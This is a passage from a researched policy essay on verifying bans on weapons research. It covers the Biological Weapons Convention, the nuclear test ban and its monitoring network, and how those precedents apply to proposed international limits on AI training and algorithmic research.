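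The parties tried to reach some agreement at their review conference in late 2001. Rissanen reports that, with less than two hours left on the last day, the American delegation offered annual meetings on condition that the conference end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference instead adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, it agreed only to annual meetings, which did not negotiate on verification.

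### Why chemical weapons were easier

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has most of what Tóth's draft proposed, including an organisation with its own inspectors. Like the biological treaty, it bans development, and whether a substance is allowed depends on its purpose. But it also lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules and sets quantities above which a state must declare the plants that handle them. Inspectors then check those plants.

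Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Even so, a laboratory may make up to 100 grams of them a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals without having to declare it, which leaves a good deal of research unmonitored. The negotiators could accept this because an army needs tonnes of chemical weapons, and making that much requires an industrial plant.

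A similar allowance for microbes would constrain a state much less. If a bacterium weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every half hour, after 50 divisions, or 25 hours, it has more than a quadrillion descendants, weighing about a kilogram. Without a fermenter, they would run out of food and space long before that. So production equipment is worth inspecting, but the size of a frozen sample is almost no guide to how much a state could soon have.

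VEREX had struggled with the same problem. American and Russian papers tried to work out how much of an agent would matter in war, but the amount depended on the type of attack, and advances in biotechnology had made the old data outdated. Another approach was to record how much of each agent states produced for lawful purposes and look for an excess. VEREX thought a limit on research stocks might work for agents with no commercial use, such as smallpox.

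Lists of chemicals have their own gaps. Robinson (2002) warned that a desperate state could use its chemical industry to make a toxic substance that the schedules did not emphasise. The Soviet Union had secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks, and states added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after somebody used one in Salisbury, England. The treaty also lets a member state demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

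### The annual reports

Since 1987 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have had one regular source of information, annual reports called confidence-building measures. Each state is supposed to describe its high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and relevant laws. In 1991 the parties added a form on past offensive and defensive research, going back to 1946.

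For decades fewer than half of the parties sent in a report in any given year, and by the early 2020s only about half did. The duty to report is political rather than legal, and the British government said in 2002 that this had made the reports less successful. No procedure exists for checking the reports, and a government that fails to send one faces no penalty. Kelly thought the form on past programmes required too little information to show how large a programme had been or whether it had ended.

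The reports can still help an analyst who has other information, as VEREX said of declarations in general. But missing reports are hard to interpret, because a small country with few laboratories may have nobody free to fill in the forms.

### Is partial verification worth having?

People who think that nobody can verify a ban on biological weapons have strong evidence. The equipment is dual-use, the quantities can be tiny, and inspectors mistakenly cleared Iraq's main biological weapons plant during the most intrusive inspections ever carried out. Such a mistake can be worse than no inspection, because the violator can cite the finding as evidence of compliance. Even Kelly, who had supported the visits, doubted that any procedure yet devised could show whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

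VERTIC, a London group that specialises in verification, argued for verification in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), calling it a missing component of the ban. Rissanen had earlier argued that a mechanism for investigating charges would leave less room for unsupported accusations. On this view, the measures do not have to catch every violation as long as they make cheating harder.

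There is a good case that declarations and visits would make weapons work harder to hide. At present a state can put such work inside an ordinary institute, and no foreigner has a right to ask about it. If the state had to declare the institute, it would have to prepare a cover story for visitors, train the staff to repeat it, and keep the tanks and records consistent with it. This would have been a lot of work for a network as large as the Soviet one, but it would add very little for a dozen scientists in a university building.

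### Back to Geneva

The parties returned to verification in December 2022, when their ninth review conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and works by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven sessions from March 2023 to December 2025.

In September 2025 the United States appeared to change its position. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust, but he did not explain how it would work. VEREX had found that there were too many publications and too much trade data to use without a narrow focus, and that translation would be expensive. AI could plausibly help with both problems, but it could not analyze unpublished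 work, and inspectors would still have to visit laboratories. States would also have to agree on whose system to trust and what data to give it.

The latest session took place from 17 to 21 August 2026, chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers it day by day. Meyer told delegates that scientists had recently used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. His draft report proposed one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation. On verification, it proposed only another working group to discuss what could be done.

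The American delegation questioned references to legally binding arrangements, and India wanted any verification to apply equally to all states. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on nearly all the topics that the verification talks might cover, and on the passage about annual reports. The UN staff calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft. That figure overstates the progress, because no part of the text binds anyone until delegates accept all of it, and the unresolved parts included disputes over trade sanctions and over whether the new bodies would need consensus to act.

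Iran and Russia objected most in recent sessions, according to CBW Events, though the United States was also alone on some points in August. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, thought agreement was still possible but warned that without it the whole process "risks imploding". The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before it reports to the next review conference in 2027.

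## 1996–2026: The Comprehensive Test Ban and the research it leaves alone

The Biological Weapons Convention is in force but has no inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a global monitoring network and an inspection method that experts have rehearsed, but it has not taken effect thirty years after diplomats finished the text.

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. One of its stated aims is to limit research; according to the preamble, an end to testing would constrain the development of new types of weapon. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, failed to agree on the text in August 1996. The UN General Assembly then adopted it by vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from the doctors' movement against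 nuclear weapons, recounts.

### Listening for explosions

When complete, the International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities in 89 countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO, sets it up from Vienna and pays local institutions to run the stations. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of the facilities, according to CTBTO (2026). An overview, CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, describes four kinds of station:

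| Stations | Number | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground, mainly from underground tests |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans, from underwater tests |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear, from atmospheric tests |
| Radionuclide | 80, with 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

A state that wanted to test would probably do it underground, so detection depends mainly on the seismic stations. Many are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Adding their recordings together raises the signal-to-noise ratio, in theory by a factor equal to the square root of the number of instruments. An array of 16 would be four times as sensitive as a single seismometer and could detect events about 0.6 magnitude units smaller. The real gain is lower, as Kitov (2026) points out in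 *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

Seismic waves can show that an explosion occurred, but not whether it was nuclear. The best proof is radioactive debris, especially xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep to the surface through cracks in the rock. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* reports that 40 radionuclide stations are designed to measure such gases. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts must check whether a detection fits the time of the suspected test and the wind direction.

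Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment housings detect tampering. The earthquake stations that the experts discussed in 1958 had no such protection against a dishonest host. In Vienna, computers combine the signals into a list of probable events, which analysts correct and publish as a bulletin. Member states receive both the data and the bulletin. Each government has to judge for itself whether anyone has broken the treaty, because the CTBTO does not rule on this.

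### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea has carried out every declared nuclear test since the first stations opened in 2000. It conducted six between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected them all.

The first of North Korea's tests, on 9 October 2006, was the hardest to detect. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about four kilotons, but the yield was under one, less than the network's designers had aimed to detect. Only a little over half of the network's stations were running. Even so, more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected xenon-133. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so only about 16% was left by then. Analysts used weather data to check that air from North Korea could have carried it there.

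The later tests were larger but did not produce more reliable radioactive evidence. The stations found no xenon from the second test, in 2009, and took more than seven weeks to find any from the third, in 2013. The network found clear radioactive evidence of only two of the six tests. Nobody seriously doubted the others, because North Korea had announced them and could hardly have faked them with thousands of tonnes of ordinary explosive. A lack of xenon would matter much more after a 50-tonne explosion that the suspected government denied.

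The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but six is a small sample. A network that detected only 61% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of detecting six in a row. The strength of the signals is better evidence that the network works, though North Korea used the same site every time and made no known attempt to muffle the explosions.

### Why nobody can inspect

The treaty takes effect only when all 44 states it names have ratified it. These states all had nuclear reactors when diplomats wrote the treaty, and nine of their ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth is Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023 to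 match the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in 2026 that Russia still runs its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to Vienna.

By then 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. A state could then request one. If at least 30 members of the 51-member executive council agreed, a team could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, five times the area the Soviet Union proposed in 1960.

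For now the inspectors can only practise. Floyd described an exercise in Namibia that brought together about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. The organisers planted evidence of an imaginary nuclear test. One team looked for it while others played the government under inspection and the governments that had asked for the visit.

### Between zero and 500 tonnes

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* says that there is no agreed definition. Both statements can be true, because the five countries' shared understanding is not written into the treaty and leaves room to argue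 about borderline experiments.

This "zero-yield" standard depends on k, the average number of atoms that each splitting atom causes to split. If k is 0.9, the reaction dies out after about ten fissions for each one that started it. If k is 1.1, one fission leads to nearly 14,000 in the hundredth generation, and the number keeps growing until the material blows apart. The standard allows a reaction that dies out but bans any that grows, however little energy it releases. It would therefore ban the hydronuclear experiments that Los Alamos carried out during the moratorium of 1958–61.

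No distant instrument can detect the smallest chain reactions that this standard bans. The network's designers intended it to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and it can now detect explosions of about 500 tonnes. Floyd told Kommersant that he expected the network to become more sensitive, but that it would never detect explosions with yields near zero because it was not built to do so.

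Analysts can detect much smaller explosions at a known test site, where they have records of past explosions for comparison. Seismic waves that start in nearly the same place and cross the same rock produce similar wiggles on a seismograph, so a computer can search for a matching pattern even when the signal is weak. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two specialists at the Livermore weapons laboratory that this method might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. It would help less at a new site, or if a cavity muffled the explosion.

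### Novaya Zemlya and Lop Nur

The United States has accused Russia and China of testing in this gap. In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, and the State Department repeated the allegation in 2024. Russia denies it. The United States has published no measurements that outsiders could use to check the claim.

An earlier case is a reason for caution. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a small seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya was a nuclear explosion. Seismologists used Scandinavian recordings to locate it under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site, and by November a panel advising the CIA had concluded that it was not a nuclear test.

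The allegation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had concealed its testing by decoupling, which means muffling an explosion in a large cavity. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75. His evidence came from a station in Kazakhstan about 720 km from the Lop Nur test site, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

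The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. After Yeaw gave his details, the CTBTO added that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18. They were far too weak for anyone to determine their cause from these data alone. Yeaw had described "a singular explosion". The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events nearly 60 km apart, though estimates from such weak signals could easily be wrong by that much.

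The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR also found a signal from the Lop Nur region at 9:18. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, which is consistent with an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of one tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, although China could have used another part of the site.

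The American claim is at least physically possible. The formula for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about 5 tonnes, if it holds for explosions so much smaller than the ones it was based on. The largest muffling effect on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. A similar effect here would make the real yield about 380 tonnes. Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake at Lop Nur suits this method. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, where the National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40, which would mean roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long cavities like tunnels, which would mean about 25 to 55 tonnes. The same recording could also have come from 5 tonnes of unmuffled mining explosive or from a small earthquake.

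Kitov's study shows how common such events are. He searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals resembling those of 76 known events in the wider region. His program produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June, but no analyst had reviewed them. Most occurred between early morning and mid-afternoon GMT, which suggested that they came from mining and other industry. The official bulletin contained only one event from the area on 22 June, 80 minutes after the time Yeaw gave, and Kitov thought it too strong to be the alleged test.

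The United States may have better evidence that it cannot publish. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic data. One specialist cited in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) took the claim seriously, partly because China had been very active at Lop Nur for years. The public evidence does not establish that a test took place. Inspectors at the site might have found a recent cavity or radioactive gas, but nobody had the right to send them.

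### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, three months before DiNanno made his accusation, President Trump said he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Energy Department, however, is responsible for testing warheads. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights.

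In February 2026 Yeaw said the United States would match low-yield Chinese and Russian tests rather than return to huge explosions in the atmosphere (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). In March DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Newsmax, *State Dept*, 2026). Russia said it would test if the United States did. By early October 2026 the United States had not carried out a nuclear test.

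The United States had, however, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency in charge of warheads, said the experiment would improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. The tunnel explosion imitated a decoupled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

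Governments could reduce the uncertainty without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, offered to work on arrangements for countries to use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest visits to each other's test sites. As a fallback, they propose openly allowing very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons. That would set the legal limit at a level the network can check, but it would also legalise explosions useful for designing weapons.

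### Weapons research without nuclear explosions

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. When President Clinton backed a zero-yield ban, he promised to maintain the weapons laboratories and pay for other ways of checking warheads. The Joint Chiefs had asked for something similar in 1963, but at that time underground tests could continue.

One of the replacements is the subcritical experiment, in which scientists use ordinary explosives to shock or squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has done more than 30 of these in tunnels in Nevada since 1997. X-ray images and other measurements show how the metal moves and breaks up under pressure, and whether it behaves differently as it ages. In other experiments, engineers set off a full-size model of a bomb's first stage with a different heavy metal in place of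 the plutonium.

None of these experiments shows a complete warhead exploding, so designers simulate the rest on a computer. They divide a model of the warhead into small pieces and calculate how pressure, heat and radiation change in each piece from one instant to the next. They then check the program against records of old tests. It is most reliable for designs close to those already tested. The United States has records from far more tests than China, which carried out 45.

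The calculations also need data on fusion fuel at extreme temperatures and pressures. At the National Ignition Facility in Livermore, California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a pellet of fuel. In a hydrogen bomb, the X-rays that crush the fuel come from the fission stage. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15, the first time such an experiment had produced more energy than the beams put in. The output was equal to about three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. These tiny explosions involve no fission chain reaction, and the United States treats them as lawful.

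### Two routes for laser fusion

In 1991, Schaper asked whether states could control laser fusion research before it reached its goal. Early theorists had expected to need lasers of 1 to 10 kilojoules. By then, estimates had risen a thousandfold, and she thought getting more energy out than the beams put in would take about one megajoule. She also reported that nobody had considered including laser fusion in a comprehensive test ban.

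Her proposal rested on the different machines that power engineers and bomb designers need. A power station loses energy at each step, so it needs a high gain, meaning the fusion energy divided by the energy of the beams. Each unit of electricity that goes into the beams gives back

gain × beam efficiency × turbine efficiency

If the beams deliver 5% of the electricity they use and the turbines convert 40% of the heat, a gain of 100 produces two units of electricity for each unit the beams use. Half of the output would have to go back into the beams, and at a gain of 50 all of it would, leaving none to sell.

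| | Power station | Weapons physics |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | At least 100 | 1 or less may be enough |
| Rate of firing | At least five times a second | About once a day |
| Most promising machine in 1991 | Beams of heavy ions | Neodymium-glass laser |
| Fuel pellets | Simple and quick to make | Varied shapes and materials |
| Main need | Efficiency | Detailed measurements |

At five shots a second, a power station would use 432,000 pellets a day, so elaborate pellets would be too expensive. Beams of heavy ions (heavy charged atoms) from an accelerator could in principle fire fast enough, but research on them had hardly begun. Schaper therefore considered the American focus on glass lasers the best sign of a military purpose.

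Funding provided more evidence. Unclassified scientific papers usually mentioned only civilian uses, but almost all funding requests in the United States relied on military ones. Germany, which had given up nuclear weapons, justified its programme entirely by civilian uses.

Schaper thought the best way to steer the research was to end secrecy and bring foreign scientists into the large programmes, as countries already did in magnetic fusion, where powerful magnets hold the hot fuel in place. She did not suggest that inspectors could enforce a ban by looking at lasers. She acknowledged that governments were mostly unwilling to let foreigners into defence laboratories. Each government would fear that the others might learn something useful, so she thought limits had the best chance when both sides were at the same stage.

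The National Ignition Facility fits her description of a military machine. It has a glass laser, fires far too slowly for a power station, and gets its money from the nuclear weapons programme. The United States never hid this. Outsiders could identify the purpose of the research but had no grounds for complaint, because the test ban did not forbid it. The type of laser is also a weaker clue than it was in 1991, since engineers have built lasers that fire several times a second, though with much less energy per pulse.

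### Has the ban limited weapons research or redirected it?

Floyd told the UN General Assembly that states have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The end of the Cold War would probably have reduced testing even without the treaty.

A state that tested secretly could still learn something, depending on the yield. Liang summarises the National Academies' 2012 assessment:

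| Yield | What a test could help with |
|---|---|
| Barely above a self-sustaining reaction | Safety, some problems in computer programs, and some simple fission designs |
| Under 100 tons | Safety and low-yield fission weapons without added fusion fuel |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs and trials of compact weapons |

A full test of a new hydrogen bomb would be much larger. Even its first stage typically releases several kilotons. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so five kilotons would take a radius of about 34 metres, and the state would have to remove nearly 170,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. Radioactive gas might still leak out. Together, the ban and the network make it hard to confirm in secret that a new hydrogen bomb works, though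 smaller experiments could escape them.

A test ban cannot, however, stop a country with enough highly enriched uranium from building a simple first bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States did not test that design before using it, because its scientists were confident that such a simple weapon would work.

The ban redirected a great deal of research in the established nuclear powers. They kept their laboratories, and the United States spent billions on lasers and computers that it might not have built if it could have kept testing. Schaper had expected laser fusion to attract creative people to the weapons laboratories and help keep them there.

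But the replacements for testing are better for maintaining old weapons than for proving new ones. The United States has not put a wholly new nuclear design into service since 1992, partly because demand was low after the Cold War and partly because designers cannot be sure how far to trust calculations about an untested design. The ban has limited their confidence more than their knowledge, and better simulations could weaken that limit without anyone breaking the treaty.

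Americans who disagree about resuming tests mostly agree that explosions can still teach designers something. DiNanno told senators that Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage. Rodgers and Bermudez oppose full-scale testing because they think America's rivals have much more left to learn from it. Specialists in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) similarly warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up.

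## 2023–2026: How the precedents apply to limits on AI research

The test ban led nuclear weapons designers to rely more on computers. AI researchers already do almost all their work on computers, so there is no explosion for other countries to detect. But companies train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few manufacturers. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore start with the chips.

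### Rules about chips and rules about methods

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on large amounts of data. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether states could verify compliance with rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. He reviewed nuclear agreements in three areas: the spread of weapons, the American and Soviet arsenals, and testing. In each area, the strongest verification system had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI rules would be no worse than the ones that states had already managed. For example, owners might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet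 Union had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The preparations are substantial. Engineers would have to find secure, affordable ways to check how a chip had been used without exposing its owner's data and software. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with powers they could quickly extend if they later agreed on stricter rules. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones.

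Baker's conclusion covers only large-scale training. A limit on research methods is harder to check, because researchers can test many methods on a few chips, and a method that works may be short enough to send in an email. Inspectors could monitor every large data centre and still miss this research. Baker's comparison also leaves out biological weapons research, which was similarly easy to hide.

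### A draft treaty that bans research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed limits on both chips and research. Its staff fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to prevent that, with the United States and China leading a coalition of states.

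The proposed treaty would limit training runs by the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) they use. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

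These limits would not hold for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 operations when states signed the treaty would need only 10^22 a little over four years later. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 16 H100s would take about five years to carry out 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to carry out 10^22. A group could then train the once-forbidden model on chips it was allowed to keep unmonitored.

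Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the number of operations needed to about a seventh, roughly two years' progress at once. Someone might also find a different approach that needs far less computing.

The draft treaty bans research that contributes to more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. It also bans research that would make the treaty harder to verify, which could include research on training one model across many scattered sites. This second ban would work like a duty of non-interference, but would apply before anyone had built the means to hide violations.

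Scher and colleagues would check the research ban mainly through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, but they also want inspectors to confirm that monitored training uses only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would itself be evidence of illegal research, so inspectors would not have to work out what the researcher intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan applied the same idea to uranium mines.

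### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher (June 2026), who co-wrote the draft, examines the research ban more closely in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He leaves open exactly which research to forbid and asks how to verify compliance. He considers three kinds of violator: a state running a secret project with good security and its own hidden data centres; an established AI company, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding, that strays into forbidden research; and academics or small groups who continue out of conviction. This last group would probably make slow progress with few resources, unless they found a new approach.

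He then lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

| Aim | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, international search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods, scanning what people ask AI systems to do |
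| Preventing the spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Protecting the weights of AI systems that can do research, keeping algorithms secret |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find covert projects, and automated checks the best way to monitor known companies. In an automated code review, an AI system would read a company's code and research documents and report only suspected violations to inspectors. The inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code, and that nobody could trick the reviewing system.

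Covert researchers might also want to use a large monitored data centre once they had a promising method. Inspectors who reviewed training code there could recognise the method and stop them. These reviews would not work against a state that had hidden a large data centre.

Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms depend on knowing where to look, because they apply to organisations or chips that somebody has declared. The IAEA's experience in Iraq before 1991 shows how little inspectors can learn from checking what has been declared. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but admits that this is speculative. Overall, he remains uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban.

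### Is a large training run like a flight test?

Missile designers need flight tests, which other countries can detect. A large training run is similar in some ways. It needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and developers cannot reliably predict what a new model can do until they have trained it.

But a launch is recognisable from a distance, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. American analysts had a similar problem with the laser at Sary Shagan, because they could measure its electricity supply but not the strength of its beam. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips to learn what they are doing.

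A missile test destroys the missile, and its makers still have to build and deploy others, whereas a training run leaves a working system that its owner can copy at once. In this respect training is more like growing a pathogen, since that research may itself produce the weapon. Anyone verifying a limit on training would have to detect a run before it finished, while an intelligence agency that notices a missile's third test flight usually still has years before the missile is deployed.

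Much of the research takes place before the large training run, in experiments that may be very small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computing went into the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

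Scher equates that half with a total of about 10^21 operations per innovation. At 40% use, eight H100s carry out

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second

so they reach 10^21 operations in about 312,500 seconds, or a little under four days. The Transformer needed much less. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, and by Barnett's estimate all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations. Eight H100s could repeat them in three and a half hours. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16.

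It also matters whether a limit applies to total operations or to the number of chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations in total, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could confirm that without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a cap on chips might have stopped it even though a cap on total operations would not have.

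Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the true totals, including failures, were higher. But researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully. The computing used to develop new innovations has been roughly doubling each year. If that continues, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would be considerably easier to find than eight.

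### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments threaten a treaty less if they cannot show which ideas matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that they often can't. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the best-known improvements on small models, and together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

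They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need about 350 times as much computing as an early kind of Transformer.

The other large gain came from correcting a rule, published in 2020, for dividing extra computing between a bigger model and more training data. In 2022 other researchers showed that the rule put too little into data, partly because it was based on work with small models. Together, the Transformer and this correction account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computing would make such improvements harder to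 discover as well as to use.

The Transformer appears in both studies and shows why these results are compatible with Barnett's. Its inventors developed it on one small machine, where it already beat the alternatives, but most of its advantage emerged later, in much larger runs. Under a ban on large runs, they would therefore probably still have invented it, but researchers would not have learned how good it was, much as the ABM Treaty let engineers build a laser indoors but not test it in orbit.

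This comparison has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated far beyond that size, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have ever more computing power. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods suited to small scale. A hidden laboratory with a few dozen chips may therefore be able to achieve more than the record of the past decade suggests.

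### The six questions

The questions that helped to sort earlier research limits get different answers for large training runs and small experiments.

| Question | Large training run | Small experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work need an observable step? | Yes, but inspectors may need access to recognise it | Often not |
| Must researchers repeat it? | One run can produce a usable system | Yes, many times |
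| Can outsiders see the legal line? | Yes, if they can count operations | No, it depends on what counts as forbidden research |
| Does any treaty forbid hiding it? | No | No |
| Can inspectors look without learning secrets? | Perhaps, with tools still in development | Hardly, since the method is the secret |
| Who settles disputes? | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

A covert project would run all its experiments on the same unmonitored machines, so inspectors who missed one experiment would miss them all. The large number of experiments that researchers run would help inspectors more if each one took place on a randomly chosen chip. If inspectors then monitored 95% of the world's chips, a project could not expect to stay hidden for long.

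Under the MIRI draft, an executive council would govern the treaty and handle disputes, with the United States and China as its first members. If one of them accused the other, the council could easily be as powerless as the Standing Consultative Commission was over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

### Telemetry, calibration and purchases

Some methods that worked in earlier treaties have plausible counterparts in AI. The nearest counterpart to open telemetry is a record of what each chip did, together with the training code needed to interpret it. Scher suggests a ledger of code, signed cryptographically so that a company cannot secretly alter it before an audit. But under START I each side could record the other's missile broadcasts and compare them with the tapes it later received, whereas training records come only from the data centre's owner. Electricity use would give inspectors some independent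 evidence, but far less than a missile's radio signal did.

American and Chinese engineers could also conduct a counterpart to the joint nuclear experiment of 1988, carrying out an agreed training run in each other's data centres to test how well their instruments measure it. They could learn how power use and network traffic relate to the number of operations. It would be harder to establish how operations relate to capability, because that relationship keeps changing, unlike the geology of the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

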